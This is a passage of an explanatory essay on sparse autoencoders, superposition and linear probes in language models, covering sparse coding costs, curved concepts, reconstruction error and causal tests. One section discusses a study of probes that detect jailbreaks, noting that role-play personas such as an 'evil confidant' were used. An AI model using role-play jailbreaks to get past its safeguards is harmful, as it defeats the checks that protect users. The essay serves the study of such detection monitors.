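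Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest speeding up FISTA by computing the overlaps between atoms in advance. This makes each iteration a single matrix multiplication, but the matrix has a row and a column for every atom. At 16,384 atoms, each iteration would need 268 million multiplications instead of 75 million, so this method would be slower on Gemma. At 524,288 atoms, the matrix would take up about a terabyte of memory.

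Training takes more compute because the codes have to be recomputed as the dictionary changes. With 16,384 atoms and 100 iterations per token, finding codes for 8 billion tokens would take about two weeks on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. With 524,288 atoms, it would take about 15 months. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say running time was not a limitation on real data, but by the same arithmetic, 50,000 tokens would take less than ten seconds with the smaller dictionary. BeFOND needs far fewer tokens, which could help a great deal, although it does more work per token than an SAE encoder.

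### The missing test of new combinations

According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. They leave building one to future work.

Researchers could start with the Amazon reviews in SAEBench, which are labeled by both product category and sentiment. They could train a sentiment classifier on reviews in which negative opinions appear only for some categories, then test it on negative reviews from the others. This would test the classifier on new combinations of sentiments and categories it had already seen in training.

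That split would test the classifier, but it wouldn't fully test the encoder, because an SAE's web training text probably includes negative reviews of every common product. To match the synthetic experiments, researchers would also have to remove the withheld combinations from that text. Filtering billions of tokens would require an automatic labeller, which would miss some of the combinations. The language model would still have been trained on them, and may have learned a separate direction for something as common as a complaint about a book. A failure could then occur because the model represents the combination as its own concept, rather than because the encoder misidentified two familiar ones.

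## What else could explain the failures?

In the jailbreak study, Smith and colleagues report that the dense linear probe still had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, where the SAE probes did clearly worse. If superposition makes linear readouts fail on new combinations of concepts, the dense probe should have failed too. Superposition therefore can't explain the difference between the two methods without some further assumption.

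### Why the linear probe succeeded

The new jailbreaks may not have produced new combinations of concepts. Smith and colleagues say that many of the jailbreaks they tried were variations on role-play. Telling the model to act as an "evil confidant" in a test prompt could therefore have activated much the same concepts as telling it to act as a "cocky genius" in a training prompt. There would then be little new cross-talk to cause errors in the probe. But the SAE probes were tested on the same prompts, so their failure would not be compositional either.

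Alternatively, a single concept such as harmful intent may be easy to read even in a crowded layer, as the earlier interference calculation suggested. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a version of this for concepts with random directions. If k concepts are active and there is no noise, a linear readout recovers all m concepts to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, once the number of dimensions reaches

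d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

For a million concepts, 100 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. The random construction that covers every possible combination needs 2.2 million. A probe for one concept needs only about 4,200, because the number of concepts, m, drops out of the formula.

Vompa's readout points along each concept's direction, so it doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training. The guarantee covers new combinations as well as familiar ones, provided the combination isn't especially likely to include concepts that overlap with the probe. Real concepts may not meet this condition. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose directions may be similar because the two concepts usually occur together. The overlap helps a readout when they do, but could cause errors for Christmas in July.

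The SAE probes probably failed because the SAE lacked a good atom for harmful intent. Ease of reading doesn't explain the failure, since an atom's score is also a linear function of the activation, and an SAE with a good atom should have done about as well as the linear probe. Training on chat data supports this explanation, because it considerably improved the best single atom, bringing it close to the dense probe in some cases.

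Nanda noted that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an atom to match. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the dictionary may contain atoms for coincidental patterns that predict the training labels just as well.

Linear decoding was sufficient in this test, although Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that when linear probes beat SAEs, this shows only that amortised inference is failing. The results best fit an SAE that didn't learn the concept's readable direction. Superposition could still have contributed by making the dictionary harder to learn, but nothing in the study suggests that it prevented a linear readout.

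### Curved concepts

Some concepts may not have a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, varying one property at a time in otherwise similar sentences. The activations for ages, temperatures and dates formed smooth curves, and those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Smooth curves and surfaces like these, within the larger activation space, are examples of manifolds.

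The shapes also affect what the model does. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent such a curve in two ways. A few atoms, all active at every point, can span the space that contains the whole curve, or each atom can cover a short stretch of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They found that in practice SAEs mix the two, with many redundant atoms active at once.

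Tiling could explain why SAE probes do worse than linear probes on unfamiliar data. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, and a researcher trains a classifier to detect weekends using every day except Sunday. The linear boundary with the widest margin runs parallel to the line between Friday and Monday, the weekdays on either side of the weekend. The linear probe therefore gives Sunday the same score as Saturday and classifies it correctly.

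Suppose an SAE has one atom for each day. The classifier learns a positive weight for the Saturday atom but none for the Sunday atom, which is never active in training. Most training examples are weekdays, so the classifier defaults to "not a weekend" and misses Sunday. This failure requires neither superposition nor an encoder error.

Better inference wouldn't necessarily help either. If the circle has radius 1, the L1 penalty for describing a day with two perpendicular pairs of opposite atoms is between 1 and 1.41. With an atom dedicated to that day, the penalty is never more than 1. Sparse coding therefore tends to favour tiling too.

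Vompa replies that "day of the week" may be curved, but each of its values, such as Monday, is still a point that a linear boundary can separate from the rest. That would allow linear readouts of particular days, but it wouldn't help an SAE probe generalise from one day to another.

Curved concepts are also compatible with superposition. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points on many manifolds, and an ordinary concept direction is the special case of a manifold that is a straight line. They use curvature to explain why SAEs learn different atoms on different runs, why steering with single atoms is unreliable and why atoms are hard to describe. The weekend example extends their argument to unfamiliar data and is still untested.

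### Concepts that span several tokens

SAEs usually encode each activation separately, although neighbouring activations often share concepts. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show why this is a problem for image models, which divide a picture into small patches. The standard SAE objective stays the same when the patches are rearranged. It therefore does not favour using the same atoms for one object across neighbouring patches, and SAEs often split the object among several atoms.

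The proposed alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a part that should vary smoothly between neighbours and a part for local detail. It recovered concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but the test favoured it because the synthetic data had the same kind of spatial structure that the method assumes. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, Spatial-SAE's atoms matched concepts and image regions more closely than those of standard SAEs, but it reconstructed fine detail less well.

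Mencattini and colleagues still assume that concepts are directions, so their explanation adds to the superposition account rather than replacing it. But it suggests that changing only the readout has limits, because FISTA also solves each activation separately and so doesn't use the same information from neighbouring tokens. The results concern concept recovery and interpretability, and don't establish that neighbouring tokens would help a language-model probe under distribution shift.

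### Information in the reconstruction error

An SAE may discard part of the activation that a probe needs, as the earlier test of dense probes on reconstructions suggested. Smith and colleagues found that using the general-purpose SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on prompts with new jailbreaks. Training the SAE on chat data only reduced the drop on new jailbreaks to 0.039. On familiar prompts, the probe could evidently use other patterns in place of the missing information, but those patterns were less reliable on the new prompts.

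A small reconstruction error can still contain important information. Vompa trained SAEs on Qwen3-4B, an open language model, and fed their reconstructions back into it. A Top-K SAE and an MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit, both explained about 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the Top-K reconstruction raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.100, compared with 0.041 for the MP-SAE. A few very large coefficients can account for most of the variance, so a reconstruction can score well while missing smaller coefficients that affect the model's predictions.

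Lost information and superposition could both contribute to the failures. If a dictionary has no atom for a concept, some of that concept's contribution to the activation will probably end up in the reconstruction error. The two problems may need different remedies, however. A large dictionary has far more atoms than the activation has dimensions, so it can usually reproduce an activation almost exactly if enough atoms are active. Allowing more active atoms could therefore restore the missing information without a new dictionary, but it would make the code harder to interpret.

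### Is there one dictionary to find?

Sparse coding assumes that a network's activations are built from one fixed list of directions. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts that there is good evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent some or many of their features as directions. But it argues that the strong version, in which they represent all or nearly all of their features this way, is probably false.

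Part of the argument is that a system can use knowledge without storing it as a separate item. A chess program can choose the better of two moves by searching many possible continuations. The choice depends on the whole search, so the program may not represent the reason for it in any single place. If parts of a language model work similarly, no dictionary will contain an atom for every piece of knowledge the model uses.

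A network might also use two dictionaries for the same activations. Suppose it stores 1,000 cities as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and climate. Some later neurons read the direction for Paris to retrieve facts about Paris, while others read the direction for size, whatever the city. A linear probe can find both directions. But the city contributions already add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute contributions, so a sum that includes both at full strength counts everything twice.

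A sparse code would describe Paris with one city atom and leave out the size atom. A linear probe for large cities could still read size directly and might work on cities absent from its training data. An SAE probe would have to learn a separate weight for each city atom, so it would fail on new cities. The linear probe would then have the advantage because "large city" is easy to read but isn't part of the sparsest description.

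A defender of a single dictionary could reply that the attributes are the true concepts because they can vary independently, while cities are only common combinations of them. A dictionary of attributes would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but it would poorly describe the neurons that look up facts about Paris, since each would appear to depend on dozens of attributes.

### Do later layers read linearly?

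Each neuron in the next layer first computes a linear function of the activation, so anything the neuron uses must affect that function's value. This is the basis of Elhage and colleagues' claim, discussed earlier, that the next layer can select a concept in one step. It is also a reason to expect training to keep important concepts linearly accessible. If the network can't use a concept that needs iterative decoding, we may learn little about how the network works by recovering that concept.

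The neuron's non-linearity weakens this objection because it can set small cross-talk to zero. But one such step has limited power, as the worst-case result for ReLU readouts in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows.

A network can compute more by combining several neurons. In the earlier plane with three concepts, the correct strength of French was the larger of two linear scores, or zero if both were negative. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer can compute the larger score, and a ReLU in the next layer can set negative values to zero. Transformers also add each layer's output to the existing activation instead of replacing it, so later layers can use the original activation to refine an earlier estimate.

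Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement an iterative algorithm similar to LISTA, so they could use concepts that a single linear readout can't recover. But the proof shows only what a transformer can do, and Vompa acknowledges that the link between this theory and how language models work is speculative.

If later layers do read a concept linearly, a new combination of concepts could cause the same kind of error in them as in a linear probe. A sparse decoder might then correctly identify a passage as French while the model behaves as if it were not. In that case, the linear readout might predict the model's behavior better than the decoder, even though the decoder would be better for checking what the passage contains.

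### What do causal tests show?

A powerful readout may compute something that the network never computes. For example, a large decoder trained on a chess program's record of the board could learn to find good moves by itself. Its accuracy would show that the record contains enough information to choose a move, but not that the program had already chosen one.

Sparse coding with a fixed dictionary has less freedom to do this because it doesn't use labels and every atom it activates must help reconstruct the activation. If the dictionary is right, a concept that sparse coding recovers did contribute to the activation, but later layers may not have used that concept.

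Causal tests address this by changing the activation and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes an atom's contribution, and steering adds or subtracts some amount of the atom. Bal applied both tests to SAE atoms whose directions closely matched known features. The main experiments used a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions.

In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched atoms never activated when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, this happened with only two of the 22. Some of these inactive atoms pointed in almost exactly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9998.

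Some atoms failed because a Top-K encoder selected other atoms instead. Some failed because two features shared a line in opposite directions, like French at +1 and legal text at −1. If an SAE learns an atom in the French direction, standard matching also counts it as a match for legal text, because the matching ignores sign. A legal text gives this atom a negative score, which the encoder sets to zero, so ablating the atom changes nothing. But subtracting the atom from the activation moves the activation towards legal text and changes the output.

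Bal found five opposite pairs in which ablation had no effect but steering through the same atom worked. A failed ablation therefore doesn't show that a direction is unused, because the encoder may not have activated the atom. Successful steering shows that the network responds when someone changes a direction, but not how the network normally uses it.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven had a closely matching atom, and one of those atoms had no causal effect. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often that happens. The 76 concepts without a close match are more informative. They fit the view that SAE dictionaries miss many concepts, especially since a handful of atoms were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. However, one person's list of concepts, tested at one layer, may not be representative.

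### How to tell the explanations apart

If the superposition account is right, a linear probe should make more errors on new combinations when the added concepts overlap more with the probe. Researchers could test this on the jailbreak data by taking the average activations for the same requests with and without each jailbreak and subtracting one from the other. The dot product of this difference with the probe would estimate how far the jailbreak shifts the probe's score. If the shifts are small, the probe's success is compatible with superposition. Researchers could then choose additions that overlap more with the probe and check whether errors rise.

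Other tests would help identify the rival explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Curved concepts | Withhold some values of a concept, such as Sundays, but keep the combinations of concepts familiar | SAE probes fail on the withheld values while linear probes succeed |
| Concepts that span tokens | Train two otherwise identical SAEs, one with a term linking neighbouring tokens | Only the linked SAE improves on shifted data |
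| Lost information | Allow more active atoms until a dense probe works equally well on the reconstruction and the activation | The SAE probe's deficit on shifted data also disappears |
| No single dictionary | Train dictionaries of many sizes and record the most atoms that any activation needs | The number changes gradually, with no sharp jump |
| Linear reading by later layers | Find new combinations on which a linear probe and an accurate sparse decoder disagree | The model's behaviour follows the linear probe |

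The dictionary-size test rests on a theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). If activations are exact sparse sums of atoms from one well-behaved dictionary, and the data include every allowed combination, then any smaller dictionary that still reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least twice as many atoms for some input. The maximum number of active atoms should therefore jump as soon as the dictionary is smaller than the original. Real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, which could hide the jump, so failing to find one would be weaker evidence than finding one.

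The earlier French text about dogs suits the test of linear reading. Its true French strength was 0.6, but the linear probe gave it a score of 0.2. Researchers could compare the model's output on such a text with its output on familiar texts whose French strengths are 0.2 and 0.6. If the output is closer to that for the 0.6 texts, later layers have probably corrected for the cross-talk.
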